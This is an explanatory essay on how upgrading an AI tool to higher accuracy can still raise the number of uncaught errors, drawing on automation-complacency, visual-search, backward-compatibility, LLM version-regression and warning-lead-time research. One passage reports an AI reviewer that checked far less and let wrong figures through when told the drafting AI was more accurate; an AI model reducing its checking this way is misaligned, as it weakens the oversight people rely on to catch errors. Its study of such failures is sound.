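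But a safety reviewer can't dismiss the experiment, because missed AI mistakes can rise sharply while the team's error rate stays steady. To estimate the share of cases in which a recruiter accepts a wrong AI answer, take the share in which she follows the AI, subtract the share she decides correctly, add the AI's error rate and halve the result. This works because she follows the AI when she accepts its answer, right or wrong, and decides correctly when she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The result is about 1 case in 100 for the 75% AI and about 7 for the 85% AI. In the rest of the team's errors, recruiters override right answers, which happens in about 23 cases in 100 with the 75% AI and 18 with the 85% AI.

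On these figures, the better AI made two-fifths fewer mistakes, but recruiters let about five times as many through. Their total errors stayed steady only because they wrongly overrode the AI less often. The size of the increase in missed mistakes is hard to believe, because it implies that recruiters with the 75% AI missed only about 5% of its mistakes, when recruiters working alone were wrong on 28% of applications. The calculation is also sensitive to small errors in the averages. An increase of some size is more credible, since recruiters clearly followed the better AI more. Where missing an AI mistake does more harm than wrongly overriding the AI, the same switch to a better AI could do net harm.

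Another difficulty is that the wording differed between the groups as well as the accuracy. Recruiters read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, but that the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. Collins suspects that the wording mattered more than the percentages. He doubts that the difference in decision quality would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. If he is right about the wording, a hospital could influence how much its staff check by rewriting the vendor's announcement.

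The study does not seem to have moved beyond its 2022 draft. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, still cites the working paper and calls its results "clear and striking". Both the article and the paper's abstract say that recruiters with the 75% AI learned its weaknesses and improved, but the paper's tables give little support for this. Their gain over recruiters without AI was 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second.

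### Newer experiments that varied accuracy

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* compared two lie-detection models, one right 54% of the time and the other 89%. The 373 participants moved further from the weaker model's verdicts than from the stronger one's. When the model judged a statement to be a lie, for instance, they moved the rating towards truth by 22 points out of 100 with the weaker model and 17 with the stronger. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.57 with the weaker model and 0.76 with the stronger. The stronger model therefore helped a lot, even though people often overruled it when it was right.

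The experimenters excluded 52 people who could not pick out the model's accuracy from a list of six figures afterwards. In a hospital, radiologists who forget the vendor's figures would still use the tool, so real users may respond less to a change in stated accuracy than these participants did.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by how much people bid to use an AI tool. The 577 participants watched an AI make ten diagrams, with one, three or five mistakes, then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram. A correct diagram would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

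If participants had expected the tool to keep working as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one mistake and 25 cents after five. Their bids therefore changed much less with accuracy than the tool's value did. This is evidence against the idea that reliance generally grows faster than accuracy. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have doubted that they could. They also didn't have to catch any mistakes, and people may be slow to adopt a better tool but still stop checking it soon after they do.

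### Operators watching reliable machines

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began testing this in simulated cockpits more than thirty years ago. In Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 24 adults steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched four gauges for malfunctions. They had to step in whenever the system missed one. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The system caught 14 of them for some people and nine for others, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes.

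People who had the alternating system were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People with a steady system caught a much smaller share, which did not differ significantly between the good system and the poor one. The good system missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, and the poor one missed seven. If operators catch the same share with either system, they miss about 70% fewer malfunctions with the good one, so upgrading from the poor system to the good one would have been safe. However, there were probably only six people using each steady system, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference.

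When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used a steady system started catching more malfunctions but still did worse than the others. The researchers suggested that people form an early opinion of a machine that always performs the same way, and then stop questioning it. An upgrade could therefore reduce checking by making a tool more consistent, even if its average accuracy barely changes. For example, a radiologist whose old tool performed badly on some days had a regular reason to look at the scans, and a more consistent tool might remove that reason.

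A journal paper by three of the same researchers, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), reported that the gap between steady and alternating automation emerged after about 20 minutes. When people only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently with both kinds of automation. This suggests that operators in the main experiment were able to spot failures but missed them because the steering and fuel tasks competed for their attention.

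Other experiments did find that the level of reliability matters. May and colleagues (1993) found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring automated systems. People who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), which draws on his dissertation work, concludes that complex tasks and long experience with a highly reliable system may severely impair people's ability to notice an unexpected state. Together, these experiments suggest that monitoring tends to get worse as reliability rises, but they don't establish that it gets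 worse fast enough to cancel the improvement in reliability.

Some of the strongest evidence in this field concerns how much of a task a machine does, rather than how accurately it does it. In *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on this question. More automation improved performance while the machine worked and made it worse when the machine failed. The harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. Because the meta-analysis compares amounts of automation, it is a mistake to cite it as proof that greater accuracy makes people complacent. It does give a hospital reason to worry if the new scan reader also starts recommending treatment.

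### Why rare mistakes are easier to miss

People may miss a larger share of mistakes after an upgrade even if they try just as hard, because rare things are harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Naito cites this kind of effect to argue that checking an AI's output may take more effort as its mistakes become rarer.

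In Wolfe's experiment, however, the miss rate rose too slowly to offset the tools' growing rarity, and the share of all images with a missed tool fell from 3.5% to 1.6% and then to 0.3%. If reviewers of AI output behaved the same way, a tenfold cut in the AI's error rate would roughly double the share of errors they miss, but far fewer errors would get through, so rarity alone would not make the upgrade harmful. Hasty responses may also explain part of the effect. In a 2007 follow-up, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared.

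### What a careful checker would do

People also choose how long to look. In Lijo's model, a worker searches each AI draft for a mistake that may or may not be there. If there is one, the chance that she still hasn't found it after V minutes is exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. Repairing a mistake costs R minutes, and missing one costs c minutes later on. If she wants to keep the total time as low as possible, and e is the AI error rate, she should check for:

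V = κ · ln(e/e\*), where e\* = κ/(c − R)

Checking isn't worth her time when the AI's error rate is below the threshold e\*. Suppose a mistake takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if she misses it. The threshold is then about 0.85%. When the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, she checks each one for about 12 minutes and misses 8.5% of the mistakes. If an upgrade halves the error rate, she checks for about 9 minutes and misses 17%, so she still misses a mistake in 0.85% of drafts.

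In this model, a worker who judges the tool perfectly stays exactly at the break-even point, so the whole benefit of the upgrade is saved time. Fewer mistakes get through only once the AI error rate is below the threshold, when she stops checking. If she overestimates the improvement, more mistakes get through than before. For example, if the error rate falls from 10% to 5% but she thinks it has fallen to 2%, she checks for only about 4 minutes, and mistakes get through in 2.1% of drafts instead of 0.85%.

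The exact balance depends on how searching is assumed to work. With other search curves, Lijo finds that the number of slipped errors changes as the AI improves. If the worker stops as soon as she finds one mistake, she misses slightly more errors with a better AI. Errors slip through in 0.84% of drafts when the AI is wrong 2% of the time, compared with 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time. Overestimating the AI never reduces the number of slipped errors, whatever the search curve.

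Lijo has not tested the model on people, but did test it on an AI reviewer that checked short business briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting AI's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Given true error rates, it checked more when the rate was higher, but it switched abruptly between checking and not checking. An organisation that uses one AI to review another should therefore review any accuracy information in the reviewer's instructions before upgrading the drafting AI.

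### Choosing a forecast for a particular workplace

These results give a rough range for the new miss rate. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Before the improvement, staff missed 30% of the tool's mistakes, so 3% of all cases had an uncaught error.

| What staff do after the upgrade | New miss rate | Cases with a slipped error |
|---|---|---|
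| Catch the same share of mistakes | 30% | 1.5% |
| Miss more only because mistakes are rarer, at the rate in Wolfe's experiment | 36% | 1.8% |
| Cut their checking in proportion to the improvement, as in Lijo's model | 60% | 3.0% |
| Stop checking | 100% | 5.0% |

The first two forecasts suit a workplace where checking is a fixed part of the job, and the last two suit one where staff decide for themselves how carefully to check. The first step in choosing between them is to find out what the staff believe about the new version. Staff who think it is much better than it is will check too little, and their own experience won't correct them quickly. After 50 correct readings in a row, a radiologist can be 95% confident only that the tool is wrong less than about 6% of the time. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 outputs in a row without finding a mistake to show that the error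 rate is below the 0.85% threshold in the example above.

Workload matters at least as much. The operators who had only gauges to watch monitored them well at every level of reliability, so a radiologist with a quiet list may keep checking a very good tool. A radiologist who is also answering the phone and supervising a trainee is more likely to stop. Checking should also fall further where it takes a long time, and where the person who skips it doesn't suffer from the mistake. Ten cents a question led people in the film experiments to consult the AI less, though they still deferred to it far too often.

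Experience protects against over-reliance less than managers might hope. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors but still got more than half of those scans wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier research, found complacency in experts as well as novices. It concluded that practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The forecast should therefore assume that reminding people to stay alert will do little to keep the miss rate down.

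An average can also hide large differences between people. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people a chatbot that was right half the time and recorded which web pages they visited to check it. Some checked every time and others never did. Whether people checked depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots and hardly at all on the particular answer. If a department's staff vary this much, an upgrade can reduce checking only among those who still check, so a manager needs to know how many of them there are and how many of the tool's mistakes they catch.

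The same experiment also found that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when its manner was warm than when it was neutral. New versions of a tool often write differently as well as more accurately, and a friendlier style could raise the miss rate even if nobody on the staff has heard that the error rate fell.

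## Finding out whether the upgrade has moved its errors

A forecast of how much people will check doesn't account for which cases they check. People who use a tool for long enough learn where it tends to fail and focus their checking there. If the upgraded tool makes new mistakes in cases they have learned to trust, more mistakes can get through even if people check as much as before.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI tool predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. She uses it to decide whom to enrol in an expensive support programme. The tool is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

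Suppose she sees 1,000 patients. The old version made 50 mistakes, all on younger patients, and she caught 40 of them. The new version makes only 20, but all are on elderly patients, and she accepts its predictions for them without checking. Twenty mistakes now get through instead of ten. Her miss rate has risen fivefold while the tool's error rate has fallen by a factor of 2.5, so the upgrade is well past the break-even point.

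The doctor may take a long time to notice that the errors have moved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a tool after an update made it worse, and notes that people may assume an update is an improvement. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people carry their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next and adjust them too little as they watch it work. If the doctor notices that the new version does better on younger patients, she may trust it more on elderly ones too.

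### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the invented example below, an upgrade raises a tool's accuracy from 80 to 85 cases in 100.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 |

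The old version got 80 cases right and the new one gets 70 of those right, so the score is 70/80, or 0.875. Another new version that fixed five of the old mistakes and made no new ones would also be right in 85 cases, but its score would be 1. A vendor that reports only accuracy would describe both upgrades the same way.

The score counts every new mistake equally, whether or not anyone is likely to catch it. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility for a particular user, which requires the new version to be right wherever she trusts the tool and the old version was right. The ten new mistakes in the table would do little harm if they were all in cases she always checks.

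A high score also gives little reassurance when the tool is very accurate. In the readmission example, the new version is wrong on 2 patients in 100. Even if the old version got both of those patients right, the new one still gets 93 of the old version's 95 right answers and scores 0.98. A better warning sign for such a tool is the share of the new version's mistakes that the old version didn't make. That share is 67% in the table, and could be 100% for the readmission tool.

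### An experiment with moving errors

To test whether incompatible updates do harm, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game of sorting objects into defective and not defective with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or pay for a perfect one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and paying for the perfect answer netted nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its answers would break even. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong. Its mistakes followed a rule they could discover, for example that it was wrong about every blue square.

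Halfway through the 150-round game, some workers got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. They did better than workers who kept the old version if the update made no new mistakes, but worse if it made mistakes in new places, because they had to learn a new rule.

The payoffs help explain why. A worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails earns $3.20 per 100 objects. If she keeps following the old rule after an update whose 15 mistakes all fall on objects she accepts, she earns 20 cents. Once she learns the new rule, she earns $3.40. In this worst case, each round under the old rule cancels the gain from 15 rounds under the new one, so five rounds under the old rule would cancel the benefit of the update over the rest of the game.

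A longer game might have favoured the upgrade, and a hospital may keep the same version for years. But the workers got feedback after every round, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn that a patient has come back, or never learn. If the vendor releases a new version every few months, the doctor may still be learning about one when the next arrives. The workers also learned simple error patterns more easily than complicated or partly random ones, so a version with fewer mistakes but no pattern to them could be harder to work with than its predecessor.

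### Training a new version to keep the old one's right answers

Developers don't usually try to prevent new mistakes, because standard training doesn't depend on what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would default, or a patient would die in hospital. They then retrained the models on 5,000 examples and compared the two versions. Every model improved, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

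The lowest score came from one of the models that predicted deaths. After the upgrade, the chance that it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived rose from 0.68 to 0.77, yet it made errors on 60% of the patients the old version had got right. This is probably an extreme case. Either the old version was right on no more than about 62% of patients, or the new one was right less often overall despite ranking patients by risk better. Few vendors would sell a first version trained on 200 examples, so real upgrades may well score higher.

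The researchers' remedy is to add a penalty during training. Models learn by minimising a loss, a number that grows as their predictions get worse. The new loss is:

New loss = L + λ·D

L is the usual loss. D is the same loss counted only on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much extra weight those cases get. If λ is 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts twice as much as the same mistake elsewhere.

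Up to a point, the penalty improved compatibility considerably with little loss of performance. Beyond that point, preserving more of the old right answers made the new model noticeably worse. A developer can try several values of λ and pick a compromise. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions, but this worked less well, partly because the new model can also learn the old one's mistakes.

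*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that other developers have trained the new model under a fixed limit on the share of the old model's right answers it may lose, or have kept the old model running and chosen between the two versions' answers case by case. A hospital usually can't retrain its vendor's model, but it can ask whether the vendor used any of these methods and what score the new version achieved.

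### When accuracy is the wrong target

Several of the same researchers went further in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* and asked whether developers should train for accuracy at all. The paper models a user who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem herself. She gains 1 point for a right decision and loses 1 point for a wrong one. She always solves the problem correctly, but the effort takes half a point off her score, so solving it is worth 0.5 points. If the AI's confidence is p, accepting its answer is worth 2p − 1 points on average, so she accepts whenever p is at least 75%.

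Suppose an AI is confident on 60 of 100 cases and unsure on 40, both before and after an upgrade. The old version gets 58 of the confident cases and 20 of the unsure ones right, for 78% accuracy. The new version gets 55 and 30 right, for 85%. With both versions, the user accepts the confident answers and solves the unsure cases herself. The wrong answers she accepts therefore rise from two to five, and the team's total falls from 76 points to 70.

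Ordinary training can produce such a version because it ignores which answers the user will accept, and a simple model can't fit every case. The paper's alternative is to train models to maximise the team's points. On an artificial dataset designed to show the problem, this lowered a simple model's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's actual score from 0.59 to 0.65 points per case.

On the four real datasets, however, the team's actual score fell for both kinds of model the researchers trained. Most of these models improved on expected points, a measure that also gives credit for the AI's confidence in the right answer. The paper also used simulated users. It makes a good case for asking where an upgrade is more accurate, but gives a buyer little reason to prefer a less accurate tool.

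### Answers that language models lose between versions

Language models can lose many right answers even when an update improves their average. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. They counted "negative flips", meaning questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. The share of right answers lost in this way is 1 minus the compatibility score. These are some of their results:

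| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School maths (GSM8K) | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | School maths (GSM8K) | +35.6 | 4.9% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Harder maths (MATH) | +23.6 | 20.0% |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 | Harder maths (MATH) | +1.8 | 55.2% |

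On the general test, Qwen3 got about 63 more of the 3,000 questions right than its predecessor. It got 365 questions wrong that its predecessor had answered correctly, and about 430 right that its predecessor had missed. The same update introduced hardly any new errors in school maths, so a vendor's figure for one kind of work is a poor guide to another.

The largest losses overstate how much the models' skills really changed. Qwen2.5 was right on only about 42% of the general questions, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses that any new version would be likely to miss. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Sheng and Lu turned off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning. A company that relies on a larger model should measure its own losses, ideally by asking each version the same question several times to separate lasting changes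 from chance.

On the multiple-choice tests, new mistakes appeared largely in cases where the old version was already unsure. This was less true of maths and hardly true at all of some coding tests. The new version's own confidence isn't a dependable guide either. On the general test, it was good at picking out new mistakes when Sheng and Lu looked only at questions the old version had got right, but only a little better than chance when they looked at all the questions, as a user without an answer key must.

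They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In the three reported examples, which used signals that compare the two versions, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points. The old version restored some correct answers that the upgrade had lost, but it also got some questions wrong that the new version had answered correctly.

### Professionals who can't see where the tool fails

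In the sorting game, workers could discover a rule for when the AI was wrong, such as "blue squares". A language model's failures are harder to predict, even for experts doing familiar work. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). This is the experiment that Lijo describes, and it first appeared as a working paper in 2023. They call the boundary of the AI's abilities "jagged" because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

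The researchers gave about half of the consultants a product development exercise that suited GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Those who used it completed 12% more of the subtasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work. The other 373 consultants had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without considerable human guidance.

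| | Right answer | Average time | Coherence of the recommendation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to using it | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the failures to over-reliance, and the shorter times fit that explanation. The introduction, a set of videos and documents about using the tool effectively, seems to have made matters worse, although the difference between the two AI groups was only borderline significant. A hospital that trains its staff to use a new version effectively should therefore also show them cases that the new version gets wrong.

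The experiment used one version of GPT-4 on a task chosen for its difficulty, so it can't show how often an upgrade does harm. But it suggests that experienced staff may not work out for themselves where a new version fails. Any list of GPT-4's weaknesses that the consultants made in 2023 would also be a poor guide to those of its successors.

### Mistakes that look right

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also asked graders who did not know the correct answer to rate how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. Without AI, wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 and right ones 6.0. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 7, after adjusting for differences between the consultants. The exact gap is uncertain because only about 20 consultants got the answer wrong without AI. Still, a manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would probably have preferred the wrong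 ones written with AI to the right ones written without it.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues more generally that the more a model's language resembles understanding, the harder its mistakes are to identify. AI checkers have a similar weakness. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested how well a language model could tell right trivia answers from three kinds of wrong ones. The model's scores imply that, with no bias towards accepting or rejecting answers, it would misjudge about 10% of answers when the wrong ones were plausible, 6% when they were on topic but clearly wrong, and less than 1% when they belonged to a different question.

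These studies don't compare mistakes between versions, so they don't show whether upgrades make mistakes more plausible. They may well, since obvious mistakes are the easiest for developers to find and fix. But removing obvious mistakes can't by itself increase the number that get through. Suppose a tool makes 60 obvious mistakes, of which people miss 5%, and 40 plausible ones, of which they miss 40%, so that 19 get through. If an upgrade removes all the obvious ones, the miss rate rises from 19% to 40%, but the number that get through falls to 16.

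More mistakes will get past reviewers only if the upgrade adds mistakes, makes the old ones more convincing, or leads people to check less. The compatibility score can detect only added mistakes. If both versions misread the same scan but the new one gives a fluent explanation, the radiologist becomes more likely to accept the misreading, but the score stays the same. Evaluators should also compare how the two versions present the mistakes they share.

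### Listing the new mistakes

Before it switches versions, a hospital can check whether errors have moved by running both versions on the same set of its own past cases with known answers. If the vendor hosts the tool, the hospital should save the old version's outputs while it still can. It can then list every case that only the new version gets wrong.

The next step is to sort these cases by features that staff would recognise, such as the patient's age or the reason for the scan, because people's habits depend on what they can see. The hospital also needs to estimate what share of the tool's mistakes staff now catch in each group. If it can't, it can use records of how often staff open the scan as a rough substitute, although people who open a scan may still miss the mistake.

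The table uses invented figures to show how this might look for 10,000 scans if radiologists keep checking each group exactly as they do now.

| Type of scan | Old mistakes | New version's mistakes | Of these, newly wrong | Share staff catch | Slipped before | Slipped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After surgery | 600 | 100 | 20 | 90% | 60 | 10 |
| Elderly patients | 150 | 100 | 30 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
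| Routine, younger adults | 50 | 200 | 180 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 800 | 400 | 230 | | 160 | 210 |

The upgrade raises the number of uncaught mistakes from 160 to 210, because most of the new mistakes are in routine scans that radiologists rarely open. A hospital that looked only at the tool's overall figures would still approve it, since the new version makes half as many mistakes and has a high compatibility score of 0.975.

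Instead of rejecting the new version entirely, the hospital could use it for surgical and elderly patients and keep the old version for routine scans of younger adults. Based on the table, only 90 mistakes would then get through.

Testing the new version on a small group takes more cases than a hospital might expect. If it makes no new mistakes in 300 scans of one type, its true rate of new mistakes on that type could still be as high as 1%. If a group is too small to test properly and staff seldom check it, the hospital should treat the new version's accuracy on that group as unknown, even if its overall accuracy is high.

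## Judging the effect of earlier warnings

An upgrade can also make a tool's warnings arrive earlier. Suppose a new version of a hospital's alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, warns staff six hours before a patient deteriorates instead of two. A nurse then has time to take blood, wait for the result and ask a doctor, so staff may check the alert better. But forecasts further ahead are usually less certain, and staff who are warned sooner may start treatment sooner, on weaker evidence.

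### When an uncertain warning is worth acting on

Forecasters analyse this trade-off with the cost-loss rule. A shopkeeper who hears that the river may flood can move her stock upstairs, which costs her C whether or not the flood comes. If she leaves the stock and the shop floods, she loses L. When the probability of a flood is p, leaving the stock costs her pL on average. As Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) show in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, she does better on average if she acts whenever:

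p > C/L

If moving the stock would save only part of it, L is the value of that part.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Running up the hill takes six villagers an hour, which is $60 of work, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $600. The villagers should therefore respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten cries might then be false, but in the fable they stop responding after two or three false alarms.

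Earlier notice often makes acting cheaper. Suppose the shopkeeper pays $200 to move her stock at short notice but only $100 with a day's warning, and a flood would ruin $1,000 of stock. Her threshold for moving it falls from a 20% chance of flooding to 10%. She will now rightly act on forecasts that give a lower chance of flooding, and will have more false alarms as a result.

The table illustrates this with 100 hypothetical storms. At short notice, the forecast gives a 50% chance of flooding for 10 storms, 15% for 20 and 1% for the other 70. In the last row, the forecast comes a day earlier and is assumed to be vaguer, giving a 16% chance for 50 storms and 1.4% for the other 50.

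| | Times she acts | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | 10 | 5 | $5,700 |
| Earlier notice, equally good forecast | 30 | 22 | $3,700 |
| Earlier notice, vaguer forecast | 50 | 42 | $5,700 |

With an equally good forecast, she gets more than four times as many false alarms but saves $2,000. Anyone who judged the new forecast by its false alarms would reject a good upgrade. With the vaguer forecast, she gets 42 false alarms and saves nothing.

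She can also wait for a better forecast. Suppose today's forecast gives a 15% chance of flooding, and moving the stock costs $100 today or $200 tomorrow. Under the simple rule, she should move it today. But suppose there is a one-in-four chance that tomorrow's forecast will be 50%, and otherwise it will be about 3%. Waiting then costs her only $75 on average, because she will usually be able to leave the stock where it is. If tomorrow's forecast will instead be either 12% or 18%, moving the stock will not be worth $200 in either case, and waiting costs her $150 on average. Jewson and colleagues conclude that a person in this position needs to know how much the forecast is likely to change, as well as the current forecast.

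*What Is Six Hours Worth?* makes the related point that emergency managers who can prepare faster for a tropical storm can base their decisions on better forecasts, because forecasts improve as the storm approaches. By the same logic, a hospital that waits two hours for blood results might gain more from speeding up its laboratory than from buying an earlier alert.

An earlier forecast can do harm if the person using it trusts it as much as a later one, or if someone else suffers the consequences when she acts on a false alarm. Otherwise, in theory, it can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it. A doctor who gives antibiotics on a weak alert exposes the patient to side effects, so C has to include harm to the patient as well as the doctor's time.

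### Longer tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are the best-known case in which more notice appeared to do harm. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) analysed tornadoes in the contiguous United States between 1986 and 2002. Warnings reduced injuries by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but were higher at longer lead times than with no warning.

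That last result depends on five tornadoes, and Simmons and Sutter do not consider it robust. Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful* reports that only about 300 of the more than 18,000 tornadoes killed anyone. Simmons said that the largest storms stay on the ground longest and are easiest to detect, so they nearly always get longer warnings. These storms may also kill people however early the warning comes. He also worried that a long warning might tempt people to drive away, since a car is more dangerous than a house in a tornado. People may also decide the warning was false when no tornado arrives within a few minutes. The researchers had no information on how the victims died, so they could not test these explanations.

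More recent data show how misleading the raw figures can be. Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain (2024), in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*, found that about 2.2% of the tornadoes that forecasters warned of between October 2007 and 2023 killed someone, compared with 0.8% of those that struck without warning. Warnings surely didn't cause the difference, since 93% of the deadly tornadoes with a warning were strong ones, which forecasters are more likely to predict. Chatwin and colleagues found no significant relationship between lead time and the chance that a tornado was deadly. But that comparison did not separate strong tornadoes from weak ones, so it could hide a real benefit of earlier warnings.

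Surveys suggest why the benefit might level off. In a pilot study of 136 visitors to the National Weather Center in Oklahoma, *A Social Perspective of Warn on Forecast* (Hoekstra, Butterworth and colleagues) found that people thought they needed about 9 minutes to take shelter, or 14 if they collected their belongings first. Tornado warnings already came an average of 13 minutes ahead. In the full survey of 320 visitors, *A preliminary look at the social perspective of warn-on-forecast* (Hoekstra, Klockow and colleagues, 2011) found that people would prefer 34 minutes' notice. With an hour's notice, they gave taking shelter a lower priority than with 15 minutes, and were slightly more inclined to flee. Most said the situation would feel less life-threatening.

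In *The Impact of Hours of Advance Notice on Protective Action*, Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues (2019) asked about 2,800 American adults to imagine that a large tornado would probably hit them in either four or eight hours, assigned at random. The two groups gave similar answers, but more people in the eight-hour group said they would wait and see, do nothing, or not know what to do. In that group, 17% used the word "shelter", compared with 20% in the four-hour group.

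Waiting and watching the forecast is a sensible use of eight hours if people act later. These surveys can't show whether they would, because the tornadoes were hypothetical. A hospital needs to know how long its staff take to respond to an alert. Lead time beyond that helps only if staff can do something with it, such as run another test.

### False alarms and later responses

The shopkeeper has to keep acting on warnings that are mostly false, and real people may stop. Suppose a weather service sends the earlier, equally good warnings to a whole street of similar shops. Every shopkeeper acted on the old warnings, but some tire of the false alarms and ignore the new warnings. The shops as a group are better off only if more than 60% of the shopkeepers still respond.

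Roulston and Smith show that forecasters should then warn less often than the cost-loss rule implies. In their simplest model, every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold for issuing a warning. If precautions cost almost nothing, the best threshold is about 58%, whereas the cost-loss rule would put it near zero. At the time, the UK's severe weather service used 60% for its early warnings. But when events were rarer and the public tolerated few false alarms, the best threshold often reduced costs by less than 5%. They add that researchers understood little about how false alarms affect people's responses.

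Later studies of tornadoes disagree about this. Roughly three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The effects of false alarms and lead time on casualties were about equal, which suggests that a weather service would gain little by accepting more false alarms to give earlier warnings.

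Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a real warning what they had done in response. Where the false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken protective action were about 18% lower. Yet nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and the actual ratio did not predict these ratings once the researchers controlled for other factors. It is hard to see how false alarms would discourage people from acting if they hardly noticed them, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

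*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys with more than 4,000 participants in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, but people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. An organisation therefore can't assume either that its staff will tolerate the extra false alarms or that they will start ignoring warnings.

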